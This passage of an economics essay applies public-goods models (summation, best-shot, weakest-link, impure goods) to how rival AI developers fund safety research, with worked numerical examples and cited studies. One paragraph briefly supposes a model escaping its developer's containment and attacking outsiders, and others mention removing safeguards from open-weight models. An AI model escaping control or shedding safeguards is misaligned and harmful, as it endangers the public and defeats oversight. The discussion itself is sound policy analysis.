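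A larger transfer changes who contributes, as Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed. If we start again from the narrow gap and 2 units move the other way, from C to A, C is left with 29 units. That is less than the 30 it would want to keep, so it stops contributing. A and B give about 7.6 and 2.6, and the total rises slightly, to 10.1. C has lost 2 units but could cut its contribution by only 1, so the other unit comes out of its private use. Each further unit that moves from C to A adds a seventh of a unit to the total.

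Faias and colleagues also conclude from this logic that contributors do not care which of them receives a windfall. If one of the three developers in the narrow gap received one more unit, each would keep 30.3 units and *G* would be 10.1, whichever developer received it. This is hard to believe of rival companies. OpenAI would surely rather have another billion dollars itself than see Anthropic get it, because Anthropic could use the money to take its customers. The conclusion follows from leaving competition out of the game, which is a good reason not to apply neutrality too literally to developers.

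Some economists have also used the model to argue for inequality. de Meza, Itaya and Myles (1997), in *In praise of inequality*, proved that making incomes so unequal that only the rich contribute can raise social welfare. Faias and colleagues describe a related result in which people who give nothing transfer income to a contributor and everyone gains. Such a transfer does not work in the wide gap. If B and C each gave A one unit, A would provide only half a unit more of the public good, which is worth about a third of a unit to B and less to C. If at least seven developers like B each gave A a unit, the larger increase in *G* would repay them all. The industry has few leading developers, so the argument for enriching the richest one is weak.

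Subsidies work better than transfers. Faias and colleagues cite a proof that small matching grants always benefit everyone when all parties contribute. Suppose that, in the narrow-gap case, a fund paid two thirds of the cost of each unit of research and charged each developer an equal fixed levy of about 5.6 units. Each would then keep 25 units, total research would reach the efficient 25, and all three would be better off. The subsidy works because it lowers what a developer gives up for another unit of research, while a transfer between contributors does not change that amount.

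### Does the richest developer carry the load?

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's result in the laboratory by unexpectedly redistributing income within groups of participants. Some groups started with equal incomes and others with unequal ones, and the redistribution made incomes either more or less equal. Total contributions were about the same as in groups whose incomes did not change, as the theory predicts, but individuals changed their own contributions by less than it predicts.

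Suppose A and C behaved like these participants after the 2-unit transfer from A to C, each adjusting by only one unit. A would give 5 and C would give 2. The total would still be 10, but A would keep 29 units and C would keep 31, so the transfer would be neutral for the public good but not for the developers. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about the total more than the reasoning behind it. It also tests redistribution, so it is weaker evidence about whether a single rich member will provide the public good for everyone.

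That prediction fits charity poorly. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in this model the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the economy grows. In the running example, a developer contributes only if its endowment is more than three times *G*. As more developers join, *G* rises towards a third of the richest developer's endowment, and eventually only developers with nearly that endowment still contribute. Real charities have many donors of ordinary means, so Andreoni concluded that the model has little predictive power unless people also have other motives for giving. Bernheim (1986) also found that assuming people care about their own contributions only through the total has untenable implications. The problem is less severe with five or six developers than with millions of donors, but it remains.

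Epoch AI's estimates of compute use at the end of 2025 allow a rough check. If these estimates are treated as endowments and the five American developers have the same preferences as the imaginary ones, only a developer using more than about 1.42 million H100-equivalents would contribute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would contribute all the safety research, while Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI would contribute none. This calculation is an illustration, but it is clearly wrong about Anthropic. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes the company as known for its strong commitment to safety, including Constitutional AI, a technique in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. The paper also quotes a former Anthropic safety researcher who complained of constant pressure to set aside what matters most.

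Anthropic would contribute if it gave safety a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.25, even though it has about 30% less compute than OpenAI. Companies probably differ by at least this much in how much they care about safety. Using AI revenue instead of compute as the endowment also changes the result, making Anthropic the only contributor among the three companies with revenue figures. I would therefore not use the model to predict which company will fund safety research.

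A proper test would measure the staff time and compute each developer spends on safety research that it publishes, and whether those amounts change as the resource gap changes. Counting papers is easier but misleading, because a company with a large safety team may keep most of its findings private, while another may publish every small result.

### When one solution is enough

For some research, the total benefit may not be the sum of the contributions. If one laboratory found a way to prove that an AI system will never take certain actions, a second, weaker proof would add nothing. Blomquist and colleagues give such formal verification methods as an example of a best-shot good, where only the best contribution counts. The calculation keeps the developers' preferences the same but replaces the sum with the best contribution.

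A developer that expects to be the sole provider gives a quarter of its endowment. In one equilibrium of the wide-gap case, A gives 15 units and the others give nothing, as with a summation good. In a second equilibrium, B gives 7.5 units and A gives nothing. A would like a better solution than B's, but not enough to give 15 units when it can use B's without contributing. A's utility is 3.574 if it relies on B and 3.532 if it does the work itself.

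With these preferences, a developer would rather rely on a rival whenever the rival's solution is at least 42% as good as its own would be. B's solution is 50% as good as A's, so A can leave the work to B. C's solution would be only 17% as good, so A would do the work itself. A wider gap between A and B would remove the bad equilibrium. If A had 60 units and B fewer than about 25, A would provide the research whatever it expected B to do.

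In the narrow gap, any of the three could be the sole provider, and the level would be 9, 8.25 or 7.75 depending on which one. Widening the gap could therefore raise the level from 9 to 15 or lower it to 7.5. The efficient level is 25 in both cases. Neutrality also fails, even for small transfers. If A is the provider in the narrow gap and passes 2 units to C, A gives 8.5 instead of 9, and C still gives nothing.

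The model does not determine which equilibrium the developers will reach. Before they settle on one, two of them may do the same work, or each may wait for another to start. A public commitment could help. If A announced a research programme and had already hired the staff, B could safely leave the problem to A. A could instead make a show of having other priorities, in the hope that B would take on the work.

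Uncertainty makes duplicated effort less wasteful. If two laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. The second laboratory adds 21 percentage points even though the world needs only one solution. It adds less if both try the same approach. Much alignment research probably lies between the summation and best-shot rules, since nobody knows in advance which approach will work and partial results often help the next team.

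Both rules assume that everyone can benefit from what one developer finds. If the least careful developer ignores a published solution and its failures harm everyone, the solution's protection depends on the weakest link instead.

### Waiting to learn from a rival

Choi and colleagues model two identical firms that can learn from each other's deployments. Each has a new AI technology that may be unsafe, and each can deploy it now or wait. Deploying reveals for certain whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw it after the first period if it is not. A firm that waits runs private tests, which sometimes miss a danger, and also sees what happens to its rival. Many AI systems rest on similar foundations, so one firm's failure suggests the other's technology may also be unsafe. But a firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters later, provided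 its technology proves safe.

The following payoffs use illustrative numbers in their formulas. The two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance of being unsafe. A safe technology earns the whole market a profit of 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs the whole market 1 in liability. Both periods count equally.

| Each firm's expected profit | First mover keeps 60%, tests catch 80% of dangers | First mover keeps 90%, tests catch 90% of dangers |
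|---|---|---|
| Both deploy now | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Both wait | 0.092 | 0.143 |
| It deploys and its rival waits | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| It waits and its rival deploys | 0.160 | 0.040 |

In the first column, a firm earns more by waiting, whether its rival deploys (0.160 instead of 0.100) or waits (0.092 instead of 0.040). Both firms therefore wait, although both would earn slightly more if both deployed. This is the free-riding of the voluntary provision game, with a deployment in place of a research paper, because the firm that deploys first pays for an experiment that its rival can use for free.

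In the second column, deploying first is worth much more, and better tests make a rival's experience less valuable. In what Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom, each firm deploys immediately, although both would earn more if they both waited.

The 60% chance of disaster is high because the paper's main analysis requires immediate deployment to be a losing bet over a single period. Otherwise, the firms would have no joint reason to wait. With a larger liability, a much smaller chance of disaster would have the same effect.

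When Choi and colleagues let the two technologies differ in safety, they find three regimes. For a given first-mover advantage, competition causes a race when risk is below a certain level. At higher risk, competition can cause too little deployment, and at very high risk nobody deploys early, whether or not the firms compete. Firms may wait to learn from each other, but even when one technology's failure reveals nothing about the other, a firm may wait in the hope that its rival will fail and leave it with the whole market.

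"Too little deployment" here means less than would maximise the firms' joint profits. The best level for the public may be lower, because the firms bear only part of the harm. Choi and colleagues show that society does best if neither firm deploys in the first period, provided the possible damage to society is large enough and later profits and harms do not count for much more than present ones. In that case, free-riding on a rival's experiment protects the public, whereas in the voluntary provision game it always leaves too little of the good. More shared learning from deployment is therefore not automatically an improvement, because the public is exposed to any harm the deployment causes.

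The paper models identical firms, so its results do not show whether the leader or a laggard would go first. It also leaves out spending on safety, which Choi and colleagues name as the next thing to add. A firm that could make its technology safer before release might neither wait for its rival nor race it.

### A gift or a duty?

In the voluntary provision game, a party that contributes nothing to a public good has only declined to buy something for others. AI developers, however, create the risks that their safety work reduces. A developer that makes its own model safe therefore seems more like a factory cleaning up its own waste than a donor paying for a streetlight.

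Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could spread responsibility for it so widely that nobody feels responsible. People now reasonably hold the leading developers and states responsible. They compare this with climate agreements, where critics object to giving countries the same duties when they did not contribute equally to the problem. They also fear that companies will invest less in safety research if others expect them to pay for all of it and share the results.

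The wide gap shows how the framing can mislead. Suppose each unit of private use creates a hazard that takes a fifth of a unit of safety work to offset. A's 45 units of private use then create a hazard of 9, B's 30 units a hazard of 6, and C's 10 units a hazard of 2. Of the 15 units of safety work A contributes, 9 only offset A's own hazard, although all 15 look like generosity in the original game. B and C owe 8 units between them and provide none. In the voluntary provision game, their free-riding is a sensible response to A's work. That may correctly predict what they will do, but it does not excuse them.

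The objection is strongest for testing and safeguards, where a developer can be asked to make its own product safe regardless of what others do. It is weaker for general research, because a small company that builds modest systems does not obviously owe its rivals a solution to alignment. However, a company that builds a system nobody can control may well owe the research needed to control it.

The incentives in the model would remain even if safety were treated as a duty. Suppose a regulator required B and C to contribute the 6 and 2 units they owe, and their work added to the same stock of research as A's. A's best response would be to cut its own contribution from 15 units to 9. The total would rise only from 15 to 17, because 6 of the 8 required units would replace work that A was already doing. Requiring each developer to test its own models would displace less work, since testing C's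 models is not a substitute for testing A's.

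## Safety work that also benefits the developer who does it

A developer that tests its own model makes a serious accident less likely for everyone and also gets a better product. Economists call a contribution that benefits both the public and the contributor an impure public good. The pure public good model leaves out the contributor's private benefit. Much of developers' safety spending is probably impure in this sense, and the private benefit changes both who contributes and how much the resource gap matters.

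### One activity, two products

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, treat a contribution as a single activity with two products. Each unit yields a fixed amount of a private benefit, which only the contributor enjoys, and a fixed amount of a public one, which everybody shares. A party buys more of the activity until the last unit is worth its price:

price = (private benefit per unit × its value to the party) + (public benefit per unit × its value to the party)

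An activity with no private benefit is a pure public good, and one with no public benefit is an ordinary purchase. Military alliances involve both kinds of benefit. Nuclear missiles deter an attack on any member, while conventional forces mostly protect the country where they are stationed, and their owner can withdraw them.

The private benefit can also be non-commercial. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, Andreoni (1990) considers donors who give partly because of guilt, social pressure or the "warm glow" of giving. Developers may get a similar benefit from safety work if their staff want to work for a careful company.

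Alignment training fits the definition well. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment work reduces the risk of accidents and misuse but also makes a model more useful, often through the same technique. It describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. An outside tester found that this version tried to satisfy any request, however dangerous. A second round of the same kind of training taught the model to refuse some requests. The first round mostly improved the product, while the second did more to benefit people who don't use it.

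Safeguards that business customers pay for are also impure public goods, but some are close to ordinary purchases. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency loses business, so it will pay for a model that does this less often. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, because almost all the victims would have no connection to it.

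Reputation and liability can give a developer a selfish reason to protect other people, because it wants to avoid scandals and lawsuits. If it had to pay for all the harm it caused, and could pay, the public benefit of its precautions would become a benefit to the developer. In practice, it may avoid paying for some of the harm, or go bankrupt before it has paid in full. Precautions also improve a developer's reputation only if outsiders can see them, and one company's accident may damage trust in its rivals too.

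The benefits of product reliability are mostly private. A coding assistant that deletes fewer files by mistake is worth more to its buyers, but the rest of the world gains little. Tests for dangerous capabilities bring the developer a much smaller return, possibly a negative one, because a bad result can force it to hold back a product it has already paid to build. The same is true of interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) when it is used mainly to detect deception.

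### Why the distribution of wealth now matters

With a pure public good, moving 2 units from A to C in the narrow gap leads A to contribute 2 units less and C to contribute 2 more. Both developers end up with the same *x* and *G* as before, the only things they care about.

A private return breaks this equivalence. A could still reach the same *x* and *G* by contributing 2 units less, but it would lose the private benefit of those units, while C would gain the private benefit of contributing 2 more. Each further unit brings a smaller private benefit, so A's last unit would now be worth more to it than it costs, and C's would be worth less. A therefore cuts its contribution by less than 2 units, and C raises its own by less than 2. These changes need not cancel out, so the total can change even though both developers contribute before and after the transfer.

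Cornes and Sandler apply this reasoning to saving. The economist Amartya Sen had proposed that poor countries favour investment projects whose income goes to people who save more of it, because saving for future generations is a public good that people undersupply. Warr replied that if saving is a pure public good, the distribution of income doesn't affect total saving. Cornes and Sandler show that Sen's proposal can still work if people also save for private reasons.

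Redistributing income can raise or lower total giving, depending on the contributors. Andreoni finds that when people value their own gifts more than other people's, moving income from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises the total. Crowding-out is also incomplete, meaning that a government grant to a charity replaces only some private donations.

### The three developers with a private return

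To add a private return to the running example, suppose each developer's utility is 0.65 ln *x* + 0.25 ln *G* + 0.10 ln *g*, where *g* is its own contribution. Its best response now satisfies:

0.65/x = 0.25/G + 0.10/g

The second term on the right is new. It grows without limit as *g* approaches zero, so every developer contributes something. This result comes from using a logarithm. If the first unit of safety work brought only a modest private return, a poor developer might still contribute nothing.

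| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of A, B and C | 8.3, 7.2 and 6.6 | 17.9, 5.9 and 1.5 |
| Private use of A, B and C | 27.7, 25.8 and 24.4 | 42.1, 24.1 and 8.5 |
| Level of the public good | 22.0 | 25.3 |
| Total if developers valued only *x* and *g* | 13.3 | 13.3 |

These figures are illustrative, and the totals use unrounded contributions. Widening the gap raises the total by 15%, compared with 50% for the pure public good. Most of the difference comes from the private return, as the last row of the table shows. If the developers placed no value on the common level of safety, each would still spend two fifteenths of its endowment on safety work for the private return. These amounts total 13.3 units however the 100 units are divided, so the gap affects only the rest of the total. In the wide gap, C contributes almost entirely for the private return. It gives 1.5 units,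 and would give 1.3 if it placed no value on the common level of safety.

The levels cannot be compared with the 10 and 15 units of the pure case, because the developers now put more weight on safety overall. A developer on its own would spend 35% of its endowment on safety work instead of 25%. A fairer comparison keeps the weight on *x* at 0.75 and divides the remaining 0.25 into 0.15 for *G* and 0.10 for *g*. The totals are then about 16.7 with the narrow gap and 18.7 with the wide gap. The private return still raises contributions in both cases, and widening the gap raises the total by only 12%.

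Developers also react less to each other. In the pure case, a contributor cut its own contribution by three quarters of a unit when the others gave one more unit. In the narrow gap with a private return, A would cut its contribution by less than a fifth of a unit.

In the narrow gap, a transfer of 2 units from A to C lowers total safety work by only about 0.04 of a unit, so redistribution is almost neutral for the public good. But A's private use falls by 1.3 units and C's rises by about as much, whereas neither changed in the pure case. In the wide gap, where C is so poor that it spends most of what it receives on private use, the same transfer lowers total safety work by about 0.4 of a unit.

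### When others' work encourages more

In the example, a developer still gives a little less when others give more, but with other preferences it might give more. The 1984 paper shows that this can happen if the private and public benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model* (Cornes and Sandler, 1994) adds that it can happen even without income effects, that is, even if others' contributions don't make the contributor feel richer.

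Murdoch and Sandler tested the idea on NATO. In the 1960s the alliance relied mainly on nuclear deterrence, so one member's spending could replace another's. They expected this to change after 1973, under a doctrine of answering an attack first with conventional weapons and only later with nuclear ones. Each European member then needed its own conventional forces, and the two kinds of weapon worked together. Their data on nine allies supported the prediction that members would cut their own spending less, or even raise it, when other members spent more.

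When a leading AI developer shares some kinds of safety work, laggards may do more of their own instead of less. If the leader publishes a better method for finding weaknesses in models, a rival's testing team can find more faults for the same money, and the rival may decide to enlarge the team. But a finished safeguard that a rival can copy is more likely to replace the rival's own work.

### What customers will pay for

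The weight of 0.10 on the private return is an assumption. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, instead derives such a return from a model of a market. In that market, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. When accidents happen, the firms lose reputation or pay fines. The provider bears none of these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

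The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, each firm decides whether to add safety training of its own, and the firms compete for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Each firm has a target level of safety and adds only what the provider has not already supplied. If the provider does more, the firms do that much less, and the final level stays the same until the provider passes their target.

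Competing firms aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals, and it counts its own gain but not their loss. In Tsoy's formulas, the firm's profit is more sensitive to its costs than the industry's profit is, by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With three firms and γ = ½, the factor is 1.67. If accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of training data, the firms' target is 29% above the level that maximises industry profit.

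With the same numbers, the firms' safety target is still about 9% below the level that maximises the sum of profits and customers' benefits, and even that benchmark leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. With three firms, the target exceeds this benchmark only when γ is above about 0.78, which means the products are close substitutes. More competitors can also lower the target, because each firm then has less profit to protect.

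For AI developers, the provider's incentives matter more, since companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are providers when they sell access to their models. The provider's safety training benefits all its customers, so it is a public good among them. But each firm bargains separately, and the provider captures only part of what the extra safety is worth. Suppose it captures half through a subscription fee, and its effective contribution to each firm's safety grows with the square root of the data it collects. As long as the firms still add training of their own, the provider collects only about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but no single firm has reason to make that offer.

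As long as the firms make up this shortfall, it wastes money but doesn't make their products less safe, because each firm repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The shortfall is more worrying for dangers that the firms have no reason to fix, but Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis. The model also has only one provider and assumes identical firms, so it cannot show how a gap between rival developers would change their safety work.

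Tsoy's paper is theoretical and has no data on what buyers pay for safety. Researchers could look for evidence by comparing the prices of similarly capable models with different safety records, or by checking whether customers leave a developer after an accident, accounting for price cuts and new releases around the same time. A survey in which buyers say they value safety would be weaker evidence, because respondents don't have to pay for it.

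### How a weak rule can backfire

If private returns are too small, a regulator might require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this can make a product less safe if the rule is weak and applies only to the last company to work on the product. In the paper's setup, a general-purpose developer builds an AI model with some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it and may make it safer. The two companies agree beforehand how to divide the revenue, which is proportional to the final level of safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

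Suppose the general-purpose developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, and every revenue and cost parameter equals 1. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below the level it reached without regulation, the general-purpose developer knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it adds nothing. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at 0.49.

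| | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can reduce safety more. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep contributing, because it would lose too much revenue by stopping.

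In the last row, regulation doubles safety and leaves both companies better off. Each wanted the other to do more, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so. A rule that binds both lets them rely on each other, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the firms or the provider never backfires by lowering total investment in safety, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the way Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so it earns less from a less safe model. In the 2025 model, the developer has already secured its share of the revenue when it decides how much to invest. A regulator worried about backfiring would therefore want to know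 whether contracts between developers and their customers fix the price before or after the safety work.

### When safety and capability overlap

A private return is good for safety if it leads developers to do safety work that nobody would otherwise do, but the benefit is less clear when the same work also makes models more capable. Guest and colleagues suggest that society should want progress on safeguards to be fast relative to progress on capabilities. Alignment work can reduce that ratio by producing insights that help build stronger models, or by attracting investment in them. Suppose each unit of private use creates a hazard that takes a fifth of a unit of safety work to offset. A unit of safety work that adds as much capability as 2 units of private use then loses 0.4 of a unit of its benefit, and it would have to add more than 5 units to do net harm.

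They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which making a system safer leads to a worse outcome. Suppose a product is worth 10, all of which goes to the developer, and an accident would cost the developer 20 and everybody together 200. With a 60% chance of an accident, the developer's expected loss from an accident is 12, more than the product is worth, so it doesn't release the product. If safety work lowers the chance to 30%, the expected loss falls to 6 and the developer releases it. The expected harm to everybody is 60, six times what the product is worth. For everybody together, the product is worth releasing only if the chance of an accident is below 5%. More safety work would help, and so would making the developer pay for more of the harm.

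The overlap also affects how much safety companies choose to provide. Laufer and colleagues model a general-purpose developer and a specialist, and let each company's cost of safety depend on how much it also invests in performance. When investing in one lowers the cost of the other and the regulator sets minimum standards for both companies, each company invests in both safety and performance and exceeds what the rules require. When investing in one raises the cost of the other, investment in both falls and each company tends to concentrate on one. If only the specialist faces a safety rule, the general-purpose developer puts all its effort into performance and leaves safety to the specialist.

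Commercial returns can also determine which safety work developers do. In the running example, suppose developers can choose between work that sells, such as safeguards for business customers, and work that reduces risk but brings no private return. If a unit of each adds equally to *G*, no developer does the second kind. A developer starts doing it only if a unit adds at least 1 + 0.4 × G/g times as much to *G* as a unit of saleable work.

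In the narrow gap, that factor is about 2.1 for A and 2.3 for C. In the wide gap, it is about 1.6 for A, 2.7 for B and 7.7 for C. The leader is the first to take on unprofitable work because it has already done most of the profitable kind. A poor developer keeps to profitable work unless unprofitable work is far more effective. Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to fund work that reduces risk without making a product much more useful, since companies are more likely to neglect it.

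The leader's advantage here depends on returns diminishing in the same way for every developer. In Tsoy's model, the provider's return on safety work grows with the number of firms it serves. A leader with many more customers than its rivals might therefore earn more from each safeguard it can sell, and keep improving those safeguards long after a smaller developer would have stopped.

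## Safety that depends on the least careful developer

A leading developer that does most of the industry's safety work protects everyone only if that work can substitute for what the laggards leave undone, and for some dangers it can't. If a laggard's model helps someone build a weapon, the leader's safeguards make little difference, however good they are. Under the weakest-link rule, the common level of safety equals the smallest contribution, and a wider resource gap lowers it.

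### Three premises

The weakest-link argument about AI has three premises:

1. One developer's failure can harm everyone.
2. Other developers' care cannot make up for that failure.
3. The poorest developer takes the least care.

The first two premises make safety a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer saw the weakest-link rule as typical of situations in which each party has a veto over the total. Without the third premise, which links safety to wealth, a wider resource gap need not matter.

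Theft of a model's weights shows when safety depends on the least careful developer. Weights are the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves, so anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's filters. If several developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs only one and will go for the worst guarded. Nobody can recall the stolen copy, however careful the other developers were. Safety therefore depends on the lowest level of security among developers with dangerous models. A lagging developer whose model can do little harm doesn't affect that minimum, even if its security is terrible, because a thief wants a model worth stealing. The capability gap determines which developers have dangerous models, and if it is wide enough, only the leader does.

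Some developers publish their models' weights. Users can then retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. If a leading developer's model refuses to help with a dangerous task, the refusal achieves little once an equally capable open model will help. Open models still trail the best closed ones, however.

If a model escapes its developer's systems and attacks outsiders, a rival's sound containment does not help the victims. However, every developer with a dangerous model adds to the chance of such an escape, so safety does not depend only on the least careful one.

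The second premise is weakest where potential victims can defend themselves. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, for as little as $50 a run. An attacker could exploit such flaws, but software companies that get the model first can fix them. One developer's care then protects people from another's carelessness, as Brooks's islander protects himself by walling off his own land. Defence against an engineered virus would be much slower, because vaccinating a population takes time.

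### The smallest contribution sets the level

In the running example, each developer wants to spend a quarter of its endowment on safety if the others do at least as much. With the narrow gap, these preferred amounts are 9, 8.25 and 7.75 units, so in the best equilibrium A and B match C's 7.75. With the wide gap, the preferred amounts are 15, 7.5 and 2.5, and in the best equilibrium everyone spends 2.5.

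The efficient level is lower than under summation, because raising safety by one unit now requires one unit from each developer, or three in all. A developer with private use *x* still values a further unit at x/(3G). At the efficient level these valuations add up to three, so total private use is 9*G*. Contributions take another 3*G*, so 12*G* = 100 and *G* is about 8.33.

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
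|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 7.75 (93% of efficient) | 2.5 (30% of efficient) |
| Summation | 10 (40% of efficient) | 15 (60% of efficient) |

These figures, like all those for the three developers, are illustrative. They show that near-equal developers can come close to the efficient level without any agreement, which they cannot do when protection depends on the sum of contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer gains nothing from free-riding because cutting its contribution cuts its own protection by the same amount.

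But the best equilibrium is one of many. Suppose that, in the narrow gap, everyone expects the others to contribute 4. Nobody then gains by giving more or less, so each gives 4. Cornes and Hartley prove that any common level from zero up to the smallest preferred amount is an equilibrium. Hirshleifer thought the parties would settle on the highest level because they all prefer it, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this prediction.

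Developers' recent behaviour looks somewhat like matching at a low level. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause, with some making their new position depend on what competitors do. Matching isn't the only explanation, since a company that simply wanted to go faster could also point to its competitors.

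### When low contributions count most

Suppose three developers have a 10%, 1% and 1% chance of a disastrous escape, and the events are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 11.8%. If the least careful developer halves its risk, the total falls to 6.9%. If the other two both halve theirs, it falls only to 10.9%. Economists call a public good "weaker-link" when the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count, and Arce and Sandler (2001) study how efficiently parties provide such goods. Most accidents probably fit this model better than one in which only the smallest contribution counts.

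One simple weaker-link rule is the harmonic mean, which is the number of contributions divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For contributions of 2, 3 and 5 it gives 2.9, below the ordinary average of 3.3 but above the minimum of 2. In the running example, this rule gives:

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of A, B and C | 3.47, 3.31 and 3.20 | 3.75, 2.62 and 1.46 |
| Common level | 3.32 | 2.25 |
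| Efficient level | 8.33 | 8.33 |

Widening the gap still reduces safety, but by about a third instead of two thirds. A no longer matches C's effort exactly, because any effort beyond C's now adds some safety.

Cornes and Hartley show that a large class of weaker-link goods, including this one, has exactly one equilibrium. They also find that when some developers contribute more, others may do the same. A developer may feel better protected when others do more and want to cut back, as under summation. But its own effort also becomes more productive, because the others' failures hold the common level down less. If low contributions count heavily enough, the second effect is stronger and the developer does more.

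Their result for the extreme case is less encouraging. As the rule approaches the strict minimum, the single equilibrium does not approach the best weakest-link equilibrium. For three identical developers with 33⅓ units each, it stays at 3⅓, while the best weakest-link equilibrium is 8⅓. A developer that raises its contribution alone lifts the common level by only a third as much as if all three raised theirs together, so it stops short of the best level. With five such developers, the level would be about 2.1. The 7.75 units in the narrow gap therefore look optimistic unless something helps developers coordinate.

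### Why the leader might pay the laggard

A had no reason to give C money under summation, but it may have one with a weakest link, even if it doesn't care about C. Vicary, who analysed such transfers in 1990, wrote that in some circumstances they "involve no altruism on the part of donors" (quoted in Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007, *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*). Lei, Tucker and Vesely give the examples of diseases and terrorism, where a rich country's safety may depend on what a poor one can afford.

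Suppose A can give units to C before anyone contributes, and all three then reach the best available equilibrium. C spends a quarter of each unit it receives on safety and keeps the rest. A must raise its own contribution by a quarter of a unit to match. A therefore gives up 1.25 units for each quarter unit of safety, or 5 units for each full unit of safety.

In the wide gap, A starts with 57.5 units of private use and a common level of 2.5, so a further unit of safety is worth 57.5/7.5, or about 7.7 units, to A. That is more than 5, so A gives to C. Once A has given 4 units, the common level is 3.5, A's private use is 52.5, and a further unit of safety is worth exactly 5, so A stops giving. In the narrow gap, a further unit is worth only about 1.2 units to A, so A gives C nothing.

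A could instead pay for C's safety work directly. The first 3⅓ units would have the same effect as giving C cash, because C would cut its own safety spending in response. After that, C has nothing left to cut, so each further unit from A raises C's safety by a full unit. Including its own matching contribution, A then pays 2 units for each unit of safety, and it is worth A's while to raise safety to 7.5.

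| Wide gap | No transfer | A gives C cash | A pays for C's safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's payment to C | 0 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Common level of safety | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Private use of A, B and C | 57.5, 27.5 and 7.5 | 52.5, 26.5 and 10.5 | 45, 22.5 and 10 |

All three developers prefer the last column to the middle one, and the middle one to the first. But free-riding returns in a new form, because B gains without paying C anything and would be glad for A to keep paying.

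The advantage of direct payment depends on the model's parameter values and on the order in which the parties act. Sandler and Vicary (2001), in *Weakest-link public goods*, study the choice between giving money and giving in kind when the parties act in sequence. In a related game from 2002, summarised by Lei and colleagues, Vicary and Sandler found that cash may be better for both sides if they are equally efficient at producing the good.

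Lei and colleagues tested the two kinds of transfer on 140 students in New Zealand. Each pair shared 10 units, split either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. The richer player could make a gift, and then both contributed to a weakest-link good. The researchers set the payoffs so that the theory predicted a common contribution level of 3 in every version, whichever kind of gift was available.

| Average level in the last 20 of 30 rounds | Cash gifts | Gifts in kind |
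|---|---|---|
| Moderate inequality | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| Strong inequality | 2.46 | 2.77 |

The richer players gave about what the theory predicted or slightly less, but all four groups fell short of 3. Cash gifts worked better than gifts in kind under moderate inequality, mainly because pairs wasted less on mismatched contributions. Gifts in kind worked better under strong inequality, because poorer players who received cash spent too much of it on themselves. When both were available, the richer players preferred to give in kind.

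Unlike AI developers, the students were not competing for customers. In the running example, C keeps 3 of the 4 units of cash for private use, which for a real developer would mean training a rival product with A's money. Direct payment only partly avoids this problem, because C can then spend its own 2.5 units on something other than safety. A real leader would therefore need a larger safety benefit than A does to justify helping a close competitor.

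### Is the poorest developer the least careful?

In these results, the poorest developer does the least for safety because all three are assumed to have the same preferences, which may not be true of real companies. The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, allows a rough check. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and each company's final score is an average on a scale where 4.0 is an A and zero is an F.

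| Company | Safety score | Grade | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 1.19 million |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 1.74 million |
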